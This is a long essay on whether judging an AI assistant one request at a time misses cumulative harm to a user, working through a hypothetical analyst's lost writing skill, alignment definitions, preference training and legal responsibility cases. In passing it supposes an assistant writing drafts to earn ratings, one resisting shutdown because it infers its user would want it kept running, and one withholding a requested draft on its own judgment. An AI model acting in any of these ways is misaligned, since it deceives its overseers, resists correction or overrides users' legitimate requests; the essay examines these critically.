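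Among the chatbot trials, Kirk and colleagues' comes closest to the part of this experiment that tested habit, since a month with a warm chatbot increased people's interest in AI companionship. But the researchers set the schedule, so the trial could not test self-control. A trial that gave regular users of an assistant both the bonus and the limits would test both. After a paid break, some people might use the assistant less because unaided work had become easier, rather than because their habit had weakened, so the trial should also test their skills.

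Even that trial would show only part of Mara's trouble. She might set a limit on her evenings but not on her reports, since she never planned to write them herself.

### What users say they have noticed

Surveys can find losses that nobody planned for, as long as the user has noticed them. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes and worries. One user in South Korea had fallen out with a friend and so talked to Claude more. "I should have talked with that friend, not you", the user said, adding that this was how they had lost the friend. No single conversation caused the loss, and the user regrets the conversations as a whole, as Mara does.

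About 17% of respondents worried that AI weakens people's ability to think, and roughly half of these, 8% of the total, said they had seen it happen. Another 12% mentioned emotional dependence, including 5% who had seen it. These figures include people who had seen it in others. Teachers and academics reported first-hand experience of lost ability two and a half to three times as often as the average respondent, presumably because they had noticed it in their students. However, 30% of respondents said AI had helped them learn.

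These figures don't measure how many users regret using AI. The interviewer asked how AI could develop in ways contrary to what people wanted or valued, after first asking about their hopes. The count would miss someone who regretted her own use but didn't mention it. It would also miss anyone who regretted it enough to quit, since Anthropic interviewed active users. Users who valued AI for emotional support were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it, so at least some of the worry comes from people who like what they get from AI.

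In another Anthropic survey, over half of Americans feared losing their independent thinking to AI, according to The Decoder. The survey included people who do not use AI, whose fear may be reasonable but cannot come from seeing AI use weaken their own skills.

### Why should December overrule January?

Suppose a survey asked Mara the right question and she said she regretted the year. She had wanted the drafts in January, and it isn't obvious why her later opinion should count for more. In December she has the advantage of knowing how the year turned out, but by then only the drawbacks remain, and she may want different things.

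Philosophers disagree about how much a person's future reasons should weigh in what she decides today. Derek Parfit argued that we take them to have authority now. He objected that *subjectivism*, the view that a person's reasons come from her desires, cannot explain this. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, thinks Parfit is only partly right, and that future reasons have this authority only sometimes.

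People often decide to do something, such as staying in to work, because they will be glad later that they did, and this seems sensible. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) suggests that such reasoning relies on a principle she calls *Reflection for Desires*. Under this principle, a person should already have a preference if she reasonably believes that she will have it later, that it will be reasonable, and that she will be no worse placed to judge then than she is now.

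Harman argues that the principle is false. One of her counterexamples is a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a child. If she has the child, she will love it and reasonably be glad that it exists. She should still wait, because her life would go much better and there is not yet a child for her to love. The same principle is more plausible for beliefs, because a belief is always meant to be true and the truth stays the same. What it is reasonable to prefer can change with a person's character and attachments.

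Harman's examples are mostly about gladness, but the argument seems to apply to regret too. Suppose that in November Mara decides she wants to become a journalist and, for the first time, cares a great deal about writing well. Her regret in December would be reasonable, but it would not show that she chose badly in January or that the assistant harmed her by the standards she had then. It would be different if she had always cared about getting her figures right and learned only in December that writing the reports was how she caught mistakes. She would then regret her choice because she knew more about how to get what she already wanted.

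Regret may be a better guide when it depends on what the person chose. The fourteen-year-old would be glad either way, because if she waited she would later love a different child. Her gladness therefore doesn't show what she should do. Harman considers a narrower principle for people who know that they will be glad if they do something and will regret it if they don't. Her counterexamples don't refute this principle, but she thinks they give some reason to doubt it, and she leaves the question open.

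### Users who never regret it

Suppose Mara had ended the year content. She still rarely sees her friends, but she has come to find them tiring and prefers the assistant. She would not report regret in a survey or want a lock. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people were less satisfied with human contact after three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot, which suggests how such a change might begin.

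Harman discusses a similar case, in which someone is considering joining the Army Reserves. He knows that serving would make him tough and respectful of authority, and that he would then value these traits, though he doesn't now. Harman thinks this person can't justify enlisting by saying he will be glad he did. By the same reasoning, Mara's contentment in December could be reasonable without showing that January was the right time to start.

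Philosophers call a preference *adaptive* when people have come to want less because less was available to them. The philosopher Jon Elster popularized the usual example, the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. If Mara stopped wanting her friends' company because they had stopped calling, her contentment would rest on an adaptive preference. But her tastes may also have changed for ordinary reasons. Someone who learns to love opera by going to it has a preference that her own choices produced, and nobody thinks she should distrust it.

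One way to find out would be to make the alternative easy again. Mara could spend a month without the assistant, perhaps for a bonus like the one in Allcott and colleagues' study, and arrange to see her friends every week. If she then wanted to keep seeing them, her earlier contentment probably came partly from having lost touch. If she went back to the assistant with relief, that would be a good reason to take her at her word.

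The contented users with actualised reality distortion are a simpler case. Harman sets aside gladness that is unreasonable or rests on misleading evidence, and this covers a user who is glad to have uncovered a conspiracy that does not exist. The user's satisfaction is therefore not evidence either way about whether the conversations were good for her.

### When regret is good evidence of harm

Mara's regret in December about her evenings is fairly good evidence, because she made the same complaint in October, when she was still enjoying them and could have acted on it. Her judgment therefore did not depend on the pleasures being over or on a later change in what she wanted.

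She made no such complaint about the reports, so we would need to know what she would have said in January if someone had described December to her. Researchers could describe to new users a year in which the assistant drafts every report, they save two hours a week, and by the end they struggle to begin one alone, then ask whether they would accept it. A year later, researchers could ask the same people whether they wish the year had gone differently. Someone who would have refused such a year and now regrets it has good grounds for complaint. If she would have accepted it, her regret may come from learning how bad the loss feels or from new ambitions, and only the first would suggest that the year was bad by her original standards.

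The later question should be whether Mara would give up the fifty drafts and the hours they saved in return for the skill. If researchers asked only whether she wishes she had the skill back, she could say yes without regretting her choice, as Caosun and Aral's worker would. They should also avoid asking on the morning of an outage, or at least ask again a few weeks later. And they should have her write a report unaided, because she may be wrong about how much she has lost.

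They would also need to ask people who did not have the assistant. An analyst who wrote all fifty reports herself might regret the late nights, and she may also have neglected her friends. If people like her regretted their year as often as users did, the assistant would probably not be the reason so many users regretted theirs.

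## Does judging an AI one request at a time miss the pattern?

Even if researchers ran all these checks and found that Mara's regret was well founded, her assistant's developer could still truthfully report that every answer she got had passed when evaluated on its own.

This exposes a gap in the test, but it does not yet show that the assistant was misaligned. An assistant can write a bad draft despite good intentions, or write fifty good ones only to get good ratings.

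Christiano's definition also doesn't specify a time span for what the principal wants. In Filan and Christiano (2021), his stereotypical bad case was an AI at cross purposes with humanity, which wants the future to contain a lot of paperclips while people want to flourish. That case didn't need a time span, because nobody wants that future today, over a year or after long thought. But whether the AI is doing what Mara wants depends on the time span.

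### A draft, a year and a considered choice

We can read "what Mara wants" as what she wants from one request, from her whole relationship with the assistant, or on reflection.

| Reading | What Mara wants | Is the assistant trying to do it? |
|---|---|---|
| For one request | A good draft by Thursday | Yes, all fifty times |
| Over the relationship | To get through her workload and still be able to write | Only if it considers the year |
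| On reflection | Whatever she would choose for Thursday after thinking it through | Only if it tries to work out what that is |

We can't tell from the drafts alone whether an assistant is aligned over the whole relationship. Imagine three assistants that write the same fifty drafts for the user. The first considers how a year of this help will affect her, wrongly guesses that she doesn't mind losing the skill of writing them herself, and writes them. By Christiano's definition it is aligned but mistaken, like the assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges. The second knows that she minds but writes the drafts anyway because they earn good ratings, so it is misaligned. The third never considers the effect of the year. It doesn't object to her keeping the skill, but it isn't trying to help her keep it either.

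An assistant that begins each task with no record of earlier ones is closest to the last of these, and it would be odd to call it disloyal. If Mara had hired a different freelancer every week, her writing would have suffered just as much, but none of them would have let her down. If one freelancer had written all fifty reports and knew it, we might expect that person to say something by the summer.

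The reading on reflection also comes from Christiano, who has described agents that serve a person's *short-term preferences-on-reflection*, meaning what she would want to happen next if she had a long time to think about it. Similarly, a chess program chooses only the next move whether it picks one at once or searches through many continuations first, but the search lets it take the rest of the game into account. An assistant built on this idea would try to work out what Mara would choose for this Thursday's report if she had thought carefully about the year, without planning her career for her. It might conclude that she would write the opening herself.

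Such an assistant could easily be wrong about what Mara would want. Wei Dai, who debated these ideas with Christiano at length, pointed out that this kind of AI might resist being switched off if it believed its user would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Christiano answered that people's preferences include being able to correct an AI and shut it down, and that developers may want to enforce this even if reflection would not demand it. Mara's assistant might similarly withhold Thursday's draft, even though she has asked for it twice, because it believes she would not want it if she thought longer.

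### A hundred requests with a small cost each

Request-by-request scores can be far from the total. Suppose Mara makes 100 requests, one in each of 100 periods, and each is worth +1 to her when the assistant fulfils it. Each also leaves her a little less able, which lowers the value of every later period by 0.03. The first request affects 99 later periods, the second affects 98, and so on down to the last, which affects none. That makes 99 + 98 + … + 0 = 4,950 reductions, for a total loss of 4,950 × 0.03 = 148.5. Her total is 100 − 148.5 = −48.5.

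An evaluator who takes the user's abilities as given scores every request +1, and in a sense is right every time. By the hundredth period, the earlier requests have left the user 2.97 below where she began. She ends up at −1.97 if the assistant helps and −2.97 if it refuses, so helping is still better by 1. The scores add up to +100 because they leave out the loss from her reduced abilities, which totals 148.5 over the hundred periods.

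The evaluator can correct this by charging each request with its carry-over effect:

| Request | Gain when made | Later periods affected | Cost in those periods | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 99 | 2.97 | −1.97 |
| 50th | 1 | 50 | 1.50 | −0.50 |
| 66th | 1 | 34 | 1.02 | −0.02 |
| 67th | 1 | 33 | 0.99 | +0.01 |
| 100th | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1.00 |

The first 66 requests are net losses. An assistant that fulfilled only the last 34 would leave her with a total of +17.17. The corrected scores for all 100 add up to −48.5, as they should, so the evaluator can still judge requests one at a time as long as each score includes the request's later effects.

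The correction depends on the figure of 0.03 and the assumption that the loss lasts. If Mara recovered and each loss shrank by 5% per period, the total loss from any one request would be at most 0.03 / 0.05 = 0.6, and all 100 requests would be worth making. If the losses were permanent and she lived well past the hundredth period, even the last 34 requests could be net losses. The experiments on skill measured neither the loss per request nor the speed of recovery for someone in her position, so an evaluator would currently have to guess both.

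### A hundred requests and one threshold

Harm can build up unevenly. Friends may put up with someone cancelling many evenings and then stop inviting them. Suppose Mara again makes 100 requests worth +1 each. This time there is no gradual harm, but she suffers a single harm of 150 if the assistant fulfils more than 50 of them. If it fulfils all 100, her total is 100 − 150 = −50.

An evaluator might judge each of these requests by the difference it makes when the other 99 are fulfilled. Since 99 is already more than 50, the harm occurs with or without that request, so fulfilling it adds a benefit of 1 and no further harm. The evaluator therefore approves all 100 requests, despite having counted every later effect correctly.

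Dividing up the harm differently does not help much. If the evaluator assigns all of it to the fifty-first request, the scores add up to −50, but refusing that request alone would change nothing, because the next one would become the fifty-first that the assistant fulfils. If the evaluator divides the harm equally, each request accounts for 1.5 of the harm and has a net value of −0.5. These scores also add up to −50, but an assistant that followed them would fulfil no requests and leave Mara with 0, while fulfilling 50 would leave her with +50.

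To find that answer, the evaluator has to compare policies. Fulfilling everything gives −50, fulfilling nothing gives 0, and stopping at fifty gives +50. The evaluator can still judge a single request, but only after settling what the assistant will do with the later ones. Fulfilling the fifty-first request leaves Mara 149 worse off than refusing it if the assistant will refuse all later requests, but 1 better off if it will fulfil them all regardless.

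Uncertainty about the threshold can make the problem easier. Suppose the harm is equally likely to come with any of the 100 fulfilled requests. Each request then adds a 1% chance of causing it, an expected loss of 1.5, and an evaluator who counts later effects will notice the problem. But if the evaluator knows that the harm comes somewhere between the fortieth request and the sixtieth, the other 99 are enough to cause it, so each request looks harmless again. Judging each request by what it adds therefore fails when the user will go well past the threshold, which heavy users are more likely to do than light ones.

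Thinking longer about each choice may not help Mara either. In the gradual case, she would see how using the assistant for a single report would hurt her later. But in the threshold case, if she thought about a single evening and assumed she would spend the others as usual, she would still choose the assistant. She would have to think about her habit as a whole, which fits Tenenbaum and Raffman's view that a series of choices can be irrational even if no single refusal was necessary.

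Her reports probably resemble the gradual case, since she loses some practice with each one. Her evenings could resemble either, because the trials on loneliness and attachment compared too few amounts of use to distinguish a steady loss from a threshold.

### Would a competent assistant have known better?

Christiano defines alignment by motives, so an assistant that causes Mara to lose her writing skills while trying to help her is aligned but not competent, and the remedy is to teach it more about her. The distinction is useful to a developer because information about carry-over effects should change what a well-meaning assistant does, while an assistant that only wanted good ratings might ignore it.

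Dai objected that this division classes urgent problems as matters of competence rather than alignment, which makes them sound less important. In an example close to Mara's evenings, he feared that even well-motivated AIs could give people new options that some parts of their motivation cannot resist, such as more addictive versions of video games and social media.

Christiano agreed this was a real problem but wanted a separate name for it, and he guessed that work on it would be perhaps ten times less cost-effective than work on alignment. He also accepted that nobody should use a definition to settle which research matters most. Dai thought the two risks were comparable in size. They were discussing the values of humanity as a whole and giving rough personal estimates, so neither estimate is strong evidence of how often a person in Mara's position comes to harm.

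Defenders of Christiano's division expect a well-motivated AI to realise that it should help people understand their own values and avoid drastic, irreversible actions in the meantime. Dai replied that realising this is easy but helping is much harder, and that nobody can tell which actions are drastic without already knowing a good deal about what matters. In Mara's case, even a clear rule against such actions would never have stopped the assistant from writing a draft, because none of its actions was drastic.

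It is fair to call an assistant incompetent if it considers Mara's year and misjudges it. The word fits less well if the assistant never considers the year because its training gave it no reason to. Teaching that assistant more about skill loss would not be enough to change its behaviour, because it would also have to treat that knowledge as relevant to the draft in front of it.

### Counting her options separately

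In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) doubt that an AI can safely serve people's intentions unless it also protects their agency as a separate goal. They are writing about superhuman AI, not today's chatbots, and claim that it will reduce people's control over their lives even if it is truthful, seeks no power and knows exactly what people want.

Mitelut and colleagues argue that an AI that acts on what people want also influences what they will want next. It can satisfy people by solving their problems or by making their wants simpler, and the researchers expect simplifying wants to be easier as problems become more complex. They do not think people would reliably notice. They review evidence that people can be mistaken in their "sense of agency", the psychologists' term for the feeling of causing one's own actions. A person could therefore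 keep feeling in charge while having fewer and fewer real choices.

Mitelut and colleagues define a person's agency as the future availability of goals that would make her life go well and that she can achieve. To protect it, they add up the values of all her goals after an action, but if the action lowered a goal's value, they first multiply the new value by a penalty factor. Suppose writing unaided and finishing work on time are each worth 5 to Mara, and the assistant's help would raise the value of finishing on time to 9 and lower the value of writing unaided to 3. The plain sum would rise from 10 to 12, so the assistant should help. With a penalty factor of 0.2, the total would be 9 + 0.2 × 3 = 9.6, less than the original 10, so it should not help.

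This rule would penalize Mara's loss, but also almost everything else, because it applies the same factor however small the decline. If one draft lowered the value of her writing from 5 to 4.97, the penalty would cut that to 0.2 × 4.97, or about 1, which is nearly as bad as losing the skill. The assistant would refuse to write her first draft in January or to give a sailor GPS. A penalty in proportion to the decline would be more sensible, but that amounts to counting each request's carry-over effect against it, as in the gradual case.

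The paper also includes a simulation in which a person chooses 10,000 times among four options that are equally rewarding on average. Random events raise or lower the value of each option, and with only these events, the person keeps using all four. Mitelut and colleagues then add an AI that recommends the option it estimates the person values most and also raises that option's value slightly, by 1/200 of the size of a random change. Over the run, the person increasingly chooses a single option.

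A nudge this small can matter because random pushes mostly cancel out. After 10,000 random pushes, an option's value has typically moved about as far as 100 pushes in one direction would move it, while 10,000 nudges in the same direction add up to 50 pushes. The leading option also gets the next nudge, which helps it stay ahead. An AI that knew only the person's original values, and never updated them, slowed the loss of options but did not prevent it. A fixed limit on how far the AI could move the values preserved the choices, though Mitelut and colleagues call this result trivial.

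The simulation shows what follows if an AI's recommendations change what people value, but it assumes that they do. Kirk and colleagues' trial gives that assumption some support on a small scale, since a month with a warm chatbot increased people's interest in AI companionship. It is also debatable whether the simulated person has lost anything. She collects more total reward with the AI than without it, measured by the values she has come to hold. She is like a version of Mara who ends the year content with the assistant and no longer wants to see her friends.

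### She also wants not to be harmed

A reader of the online summary of *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* argued that agency needs no separate treatment, because wanting it is a typical human value and an AI that learned human values properly would learn to protect it. The summary's author broadly agreed but thought agency should have priority, probably outside the usual optimisation, because an AI that trades it off against everything else will gradually reduce it. He added that human values are flexible, and that nothing in our biology sets a firm limit on how much agency we can lose.

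The reader's reply is persuasive in Mara's case. She wants the draft, but she also wants to remain able to write one herself. An assistant that tries to do what she wants should take both into account, and this conclusion doesn't require a new definition of alignment.

But to act on the second want, the assistant has to know that drafting her reports wears down her skill, and roughly how fast. It also has to know whether she thinks by writing or is only filling in a template. If the harm has a threshold, the assistant needs a count of what she has asked for so far and some idea of what she will ask for next. A system without memory lacks this information, and even one with memory would miss the requests she makes to a different assistant.

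The reply also assumes that she will still want to keep the skill at the end of the year. If relying on the assistant gradually weakens that wish, an assistant that keeps updating its view of what she wants will have less and less reason to protect the skill. Mitelut and colleagues' worry applies most strongly here. It supports giving some weight to what she said in January, but an assistant that always held to her January wishes would ignore every ordinary change of mind.

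### What a preference model learns from single answers

Developers train assistants mostly on raters' judgments of individual responses. Anderson and colleagues point out that these judgments are cheap to collect and easy to train on. The results that matter for a person's life arrive late and are hard to observe or trace to a particular answer, so training relies on the more plentiful judgments.

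Suppose a rater compares two responses to Mara's request, a complete draft and an outline with three questions about her figures. The rater will probably prefer the draft, since she asked for one, and a preference model trained on many such choices learns to score drafts higher. If the developer told the rater how a draft would harm Mara later, the rater could mark it down, which would deal with the gradual case. In the threshold case, even a rater who knew everything about her would choose the draft every time, because each comparison covers only one request. The developer would have to show the rater two ways of handling the whole year.

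Anderson and colleagues think that training on preferences works well when people can judge success immediately, as with working code or a clear explanation, and they focus on relationships, hard decisions and other personal matters. Being able to judge an answer immediately protects users from bad answers, but relying on good ones can still weaken their skills or limit what they learn. Mara's reports are the kind of work that Anderson and colleagues regard as safe, because she could tell within minutes whether a draft was good, yet she still lost the skill. Shen and Tamkin's programmers also had working code, but they learned less from producing it.

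Denton and colleagues use the term *alignment myopia* for focusing narrowly on what people prefer in the moment and paying too little attention to later consequences. In their view, current methods rest on the assumption that momentary preferences are a reliable guide to what benefits people over time. Methods that train a model on written principles depend less on raters, but they still generally apply the principles to each output in isolation.

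Denton and colleagues also explain why evidence about long-term effects seldom reaches training. Diary studies and surveys that follow the same people for months are hard to run on a large scale. Their results usually arrive after the developer has finished the model, and they rarely identify which of the model's behaviours was responsible, because so much else happens in people's lives. Denton and colleagues do not blame training alone for the harms they list. Their paper makes a good case that current training ignores long-term effects, but because it reviews other people's research and tests no alternative method, it does not show how much harm this causes.

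In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that had made it overly flattering. Anderson and colleagues cite such rollbacks as a sign that optimising for short-term approval can make a model act against its users' long-term interests. Sharma and colleagues similarly found that users rated some risky conversations highly. Anderson and colleagues add that users complained again when the assistant later became colder, so developers can't tell from complaints alone how far to correct the flattery.

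However, flattery is much easier to spot than Mara's problem. A careful reader can recognise it in a single answer, so a developer can look for it while still evaluating requests one at a time. A sound draft of a weekly report contains no comparable flaw.

### A longer record of the wrong thing

Measuring an AI's success over months may not be enough. Companies that recommend videos, posts and products have tried a similar approach. Denton and colleagues recount that early recommender systems were designed to maximise clicks, views and likes. Researchers and platforms later recognised that these often diverged from what users wanted in the longer term, and turned to measures of long-term value. But most of the new measures tracked how long people stayed with the service or how much they kept using it. Optimising for them often failed to reduce addiction and damage to relationships, and sometimes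 made these harms worse. Some platforms have asked users about their wellbeing or tried nudging them towards healthier use, but Denton and colleagues regard the problem as unsolved.

The two cases with 100 requests show why retention is a poor stand-in for benefit. Mara comes back 100 times in both, as she would if the requests did her no harm and left her with +100. A company that tracked her use for the whole period would record the same perfect retention for totals of +100, −48.5 and −50.

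Dependence can even improve the figure, because Mara is less likely to cancel her subscription if she can no longer start a report by herself. Anderson and colleagues point out that usage-based prices and retention targets reward continued interaction even when the user would be better off with less of it.

One advantage of training on single answers is that the assistant isn't rewarded today for making Mara need another draft next week. It may wear down her skill, but only as a side effect. If a developer rewarded the assistant for keeping her as a user all year, any behaviour that made her less able to manage alone would increase the reward, and training could produce and strengthen that behaviour without anyone intending it. Training over the longer period would then make her situation worse. Before lengthening the period, a developer would need a measure that distinguishes users who return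 because the assistant is useful from those who return because they can no longer do without it.

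## Who is responsible for the sum?

Mara's assistant wrote the drafts she asked for, and four parties contributed to the result: the assistant, the company that developed it, the business that offered it to her as a product (often the same company), and Mara. Nobody trained the assistant to keep her subscribed. If the developer had rewarded it for that, and the training had made her less able to manage alone, the developer would plainly share the blame for how her year turned out.

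"Responsible" has several meanings here. *Causal responsibility* belongs to whatever contributed to the outcome, which includes all four parties and Mara's weekly deadline. *Moral responsibility* means deserving blame or praise. A driver whose brakes fail without warning causes a crash but is not to blame for it. *Role responsibility* comes with a position, as when a swimming teacher has to watch her pupils. *Legal responsibility*, or liability, is what a court or regulator can enforce. An employer may have to pay for an employee's mistake even though the employer did nothing wrong.

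### Could the assistant be to blame?

Philosophers usually hold that an agent is to blame for an outcome only if it controlled its actions and knew, or could have found out, their likely results. An agent controls whether it writes a draft only if it can recognise a reason against writing it and hold back for that reason. Many philosophers add that the agent must understand moral reasons, because otherwise blaming it makes no more sense than blaming a dog for taking food.

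Assistants appear to meet some of these conditions. When asked, they can describe what Mara stands to lose, and they can decline requests. Whether they understand moral reasons is disputed, and what they say about morality is poor evidence, because they learned to say it from people who do understand moral reasons.

Blaming an assistant for the whole year would also require that a single agent wrote all fifty drafts. An assistant with memory might count as a single agent, but an assistant with no record of earlier conversations would be responsible for only one sound draft, like a freelancer hired for a week.

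If the assistant cannot be blamed, its share of the blame does not automatically pass to someone else. When a dog bites a visitor, the owner is to blame for leaving the gate open, which is a different fault from biting. Likewise, the developer is responsible for the policy it chose and for whether it tested that policy's effects over a year. The business is responsible for its memory settings, prices, notifications and advertising. People at these companies chose the rule by which the assistant answered all of Mara's requests, even though nobody chose the pattern those requests formed over the year.

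Developers can also foresee harm that can't be seen in any single request. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant has ten million users and one in a thousand ends the year as Mara did. In January the developer could not know who these people would be, but it could expect about 10,000 of them, and a policy that halved the rate would spare about 5,000.

### A thousand turns of the switch

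In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argues against the excuse that no single act made a difference. He imagines a thousand torturers, each with one victim who starts the day in mild pain. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. No victim can feel the difference any one turn makes, but by the end each is in severe pain.

In a second version, each torturer presses a button that turns each of the thousand victims' switches once. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit calls them the Harmless Torturers and argues that they still act wrongly.

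He has two ways of reaching that conclusion. One is to say that a difference can be real even if nobody feels it, as the blog post on Quinn's device did. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in a reply to Parfit, recounts an example that involves helping rather than harming, in which people donate pints of water to a thousand wounded men, so that each pint adds a thousandth of a pint to each man's ration. If every further pint left a thirsty man's pain at least as bad as before, nine hundred pints would give him no relief.

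The other way works even if unfelt differences do not matter. An act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. In the Harmless Torturers case, the set includes other people's acts, and we might doubt that a torturer is responsible for those. That doubt disappears when one torturer makes all thousand turns on one victim, because he performed the whole set himself and knew where it was leading. He cannot defend himself by showing that each turn was harmless, because the complaint against him is about all the turns together.

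Mara's assistant is closer to the torturer with one victim than to the Harmless Torturers, since it wrote all fifty drafts for the same person. Its developer therefore cannot excuse it on the grounds that no single draft noticeably harmed her. That rules out one defence, but it does not show that Mara was wronged. Unlike the torturer's victim, who neither asked for the turns nor gained from them, she asked for every draft and got something useful each time.

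A fairer comparison combines Parfit's torturer with Quinn's man and his device. Suppose the man cannot reach the dial, so a technician turns it up one setting a week at his request until it reaches 1,000. Like the torturer, she has made a thousand imperceptible additions to one person's pain, but calling her a torturer seems wrong. It would also be odd for her to deny any part in the result, especially if she had watched a hundred earlier clients end up the same way. How responsible she is depends on what the man agreed to.

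### Consent to the parts and to the whole

Agreeing to each part does not always mean agreeing to the whole. A patient may be willing to take either of two drugs, each safe alone, but not both together. Mara's position is less clear, because she made her requests in order and knew, when she asked for the fiftieth draft, that she had already had forty-nine.

What the user agreed to depends on what she knew about the loss of skill. If she knew how much skill each draft took away, she accepted each small loss along with its benefit, and accepting all the losses comes close to accepting the total. If she did not know, she agreed to receive the drafts but not to lose the skill.

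Even when a user has full knowledge, her consent to each request is not consent to the sum if the harm arrives at a threshold. Her consent to the hundredth request shows only that she prefers a hundred to ninety-nine, and nobody asked her whether she prefers a hundred to none.

Suppose first that Mara reads in January how a year of delegation tends to affect people's writing and decides that the time saved is worth it. She has then agreed to the year as a whole, so the assistant does not wrong her by drafting her reports, even if she later regrets the choice.

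Her evenings are harder to judge, because a person can foresee what her choices will add up to without agreeing to it. By October she knew how the evenings were affecting her friendships and wanted to cut back, yet she kept asking for one more. If she never told the assistant that she wanted to cut back, it was hardly at fault. If she had told it and asked it to hold her to that, her own request would have given it a reason to hesitate.

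Now suppose that only the assistant foresees the result, perhaps because its developer has followed thousands of similar users. Mara's requests are still sincere and nobody has lied to her, but she thinks the draft has no downside and the assistant knows that it does. Her consent does not cover a downside that the assistant knew about and didn't mention. The supplier's responsibility is greatest in this case. It is also easy to meet, because one honest sentence in February would let her make an informed choice.

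Such an assistant would know only how these years usually go, and the warning would be of no use to an analyst who merely fills in a template. A research team may also have this knowledge without passing it on to the assistant, which might excuse the assistant but not the company.

If nobody foresees the result, we have to ask who should have found out. Mara could have tested herself by writing one report alone, but she had little reason to while the drafts were good. Her provider could compare many users over many months, which no user can do. In 2022, a developer could fairly have said that nobody knew. After the experiments by Shen and Tamkin, Liu and colleagues and others, developers would find it harder to claim they had no reason to look, although none of those experiments measured a year like Mara's.

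### What the supplier can see and what it earns

An assistant without memory cannot notice a pattern across conversations, but the company decides how much the assistant remembers and may keep conversations the assistant can't recall. If forgetting removed all responsibility, companies would have a reason to build forgetful assistants. However, Mara may not want the company to track how many evenings she spends with the assistant.

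Profiting from repeat customers, as a baker does, is not wrong in itself. The profit matters more when it comes from what the customer regrets, as it would for Mara's provider if dependence kept her subscribed. A useful test is whether the company would have earned less from her if she had kept her skill. If so, it had a reason to stay silent, and its silence is harder to excuse.

### The case for leaving it with Mara

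Mara is an adult who asked for honest work and got it. She could have stopped in any week, though her Thursday would have been harder. If each draft saved her two hours, she gained about a hundred hours over the year, and it seems unfair for her to keep that time while someone else is held responsible for the downsides.

She was also the only person who knew what writing did for her. The same fifty drafts would only help an analyst whose reports need no thought. To tell the two users apart, a company would have to question its users about their lives or monitor them closely, and many would resent it. If companies were held responsible for the total, they would probably protect themselves by warning or refusing everyone, so users who had judged well would be treated like those who had not. If a friend drove someone to work every day for a year and the passenger got less exercise, we would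 not blame the friend.

This is a good argument for most of what happened to her reports, but it is weaker if the company knew something she did not. A provider may have records of millions of users, while the friend with the car has one passenger and no special knowledge of fitness. The argument also seems to assume that if Mara is responsible, nobody else can be. She can be responsible for asking while the company is responsible for the rule its assistant followed when it answered.

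### Gamblers who wanted every bet

Courts have had to decide similar questions about gamblers, who want each bet when they place it but regret the total. Between June 2005 and August 2006, Harry Kakavas lost 20.5 million Australian dollars playing baccarat at a Melbourne casino. He had a diagnosis of pathological gambling and said the casino had lured him with rebates on his losses and flights on its private jet. He claimed it had acted unconscionably, which here means knowingly taking unfair advantage of someone whose condition seriously affects his ability to judge his own interests.

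In *Kakavas v Crown Melbourne Limited* (2013), the High Court of Australia ruled unanimously against Kakavas, a gambler who had sued a casino over his losses. The judges considered "the whole course of dealing" between the two sides, as the legal test required, rather than each bet separately. But they noted that neither side had cited a successful claim of this kind for the net loss from many transactions over many months.

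Kakavas argued that he could not make sensible decisions while he was at the table. The judges answered that he had decided to go to the casino many times while he was away from the table and not gripped by the urge to gamble. They also stressed that in gambling each side openly sets out to take the other's money. They would have been more willing to see a gambler as a victim if he had been, for example, visibly drunk, adolescent or incompetent.

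Robinson's *The Conscience of the King* criticises the ruling for limiting the relief available against unconscionable behaviour. The law firm Addisons thinks a gambler might still win a future claim under the ruling if a continuous compulsion made him unable to stay away, and the operator knew this and actively exploited it.

The court's reasoning fits Mara's reports, since she delegated them calmly. It fits her evenings less well, because her calm decision in October was to cut down. It is also easier to stay away from a casino than from an assistant she needs for work. And Anthropic says its assistant should care about people's deep interests, whereas the High Court described gambling as an activity in which "no quarter is asked and none is given".

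An English case shows what a supplier's promise can change. Mr Calvert, a greyhound trainer and pathological gambler, bet by telephone with the bookmaker William Hill. On 5 June 2006, after staking £113,000 in an hour, he asked the company to bar him. An employee told him that he would not be able to bet with it by telephone for six months, but failed to put the ban into effect. Between August and December, Calvert lost about £1.9 million.

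The trial judge found that William Hill had no general duty to protect problem gamblers from themselves. But John's assurances had created a narrow duty to keep Calvert from betting with the company by telephone, and the company had breached it. Calvert still recovered nothing, because the judge thought that Calvert would probably have ruined himself anyway, though more slowly, with other bookmakers by the end of 2007.

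The Court of Appeal upheld that result in *Calvert v William Hill Credit Ltd* (2008). It held that William Hill had promised only to refuse Calvert's telephone bets, not to stop him gambling, so the court had to take into account what he would have lost elsewhere. It did not reason that his decision to bet broke the link between the company's failure and his loss.

In *Calvert v William Hill Credit Ltd*, a promise to one customer therefore counted for more than a general statement of good intentions. According to a summary of the trial judgment, the judge was not persuaded that having a policy on responsible gambling meant the company had accepted responsibility for all its problem gamblers. By analogy, a published statement that an assistant cares about its users might create no duty to Mara. If her provider had agreed to her request to lock her out after ten at night, her position would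 be much closer to Calvert's.

Calvert also argued that William Hill had become his *fiduciary*, someone who undertakes to act for another and owes them loyalty. The Court of Appeal found no merit in this, because the telephone call was meant to suspend a business relationship, not to create one of trust. But the court named agents among those who commonly owe fiduciary duties. AI developers call the user a "principal", which does not create a legal duty, but a company that says its product acts on Mara's behalf is harder to compare with a bookmaker.

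### She could have got it elsewhere

Calvert lost his case because he would have found other bookmakers, and Mara could have found other assistants. If a rival would have given her the same fifty drafts, her provider could say that it made no difference to her year.

Morally, this is a weak excuse. Parfit gives the example of two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither made a difference to whether he died, but both are to blame. The trial judge in Calvert's case also limited the excuse, saying that if Calvert had arranged for every bookmaker to exclude him, one of them could not have escaped liability by arguing that another would have been just as careless.

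The availability of other assistants affects what a supplier could have achieved. If Mara would have responded to a refusal by going to a rival, refusing would not have saved her skill, though telling her about the risk might have. If she had spread her requests over several assistants, each would be more like a Harmless Torturer, contributing slightly to a loss that none could see. Parfit's argument applies to such a group when its members know what they are doing together, but these assistants would not know about each other's part in the loss.

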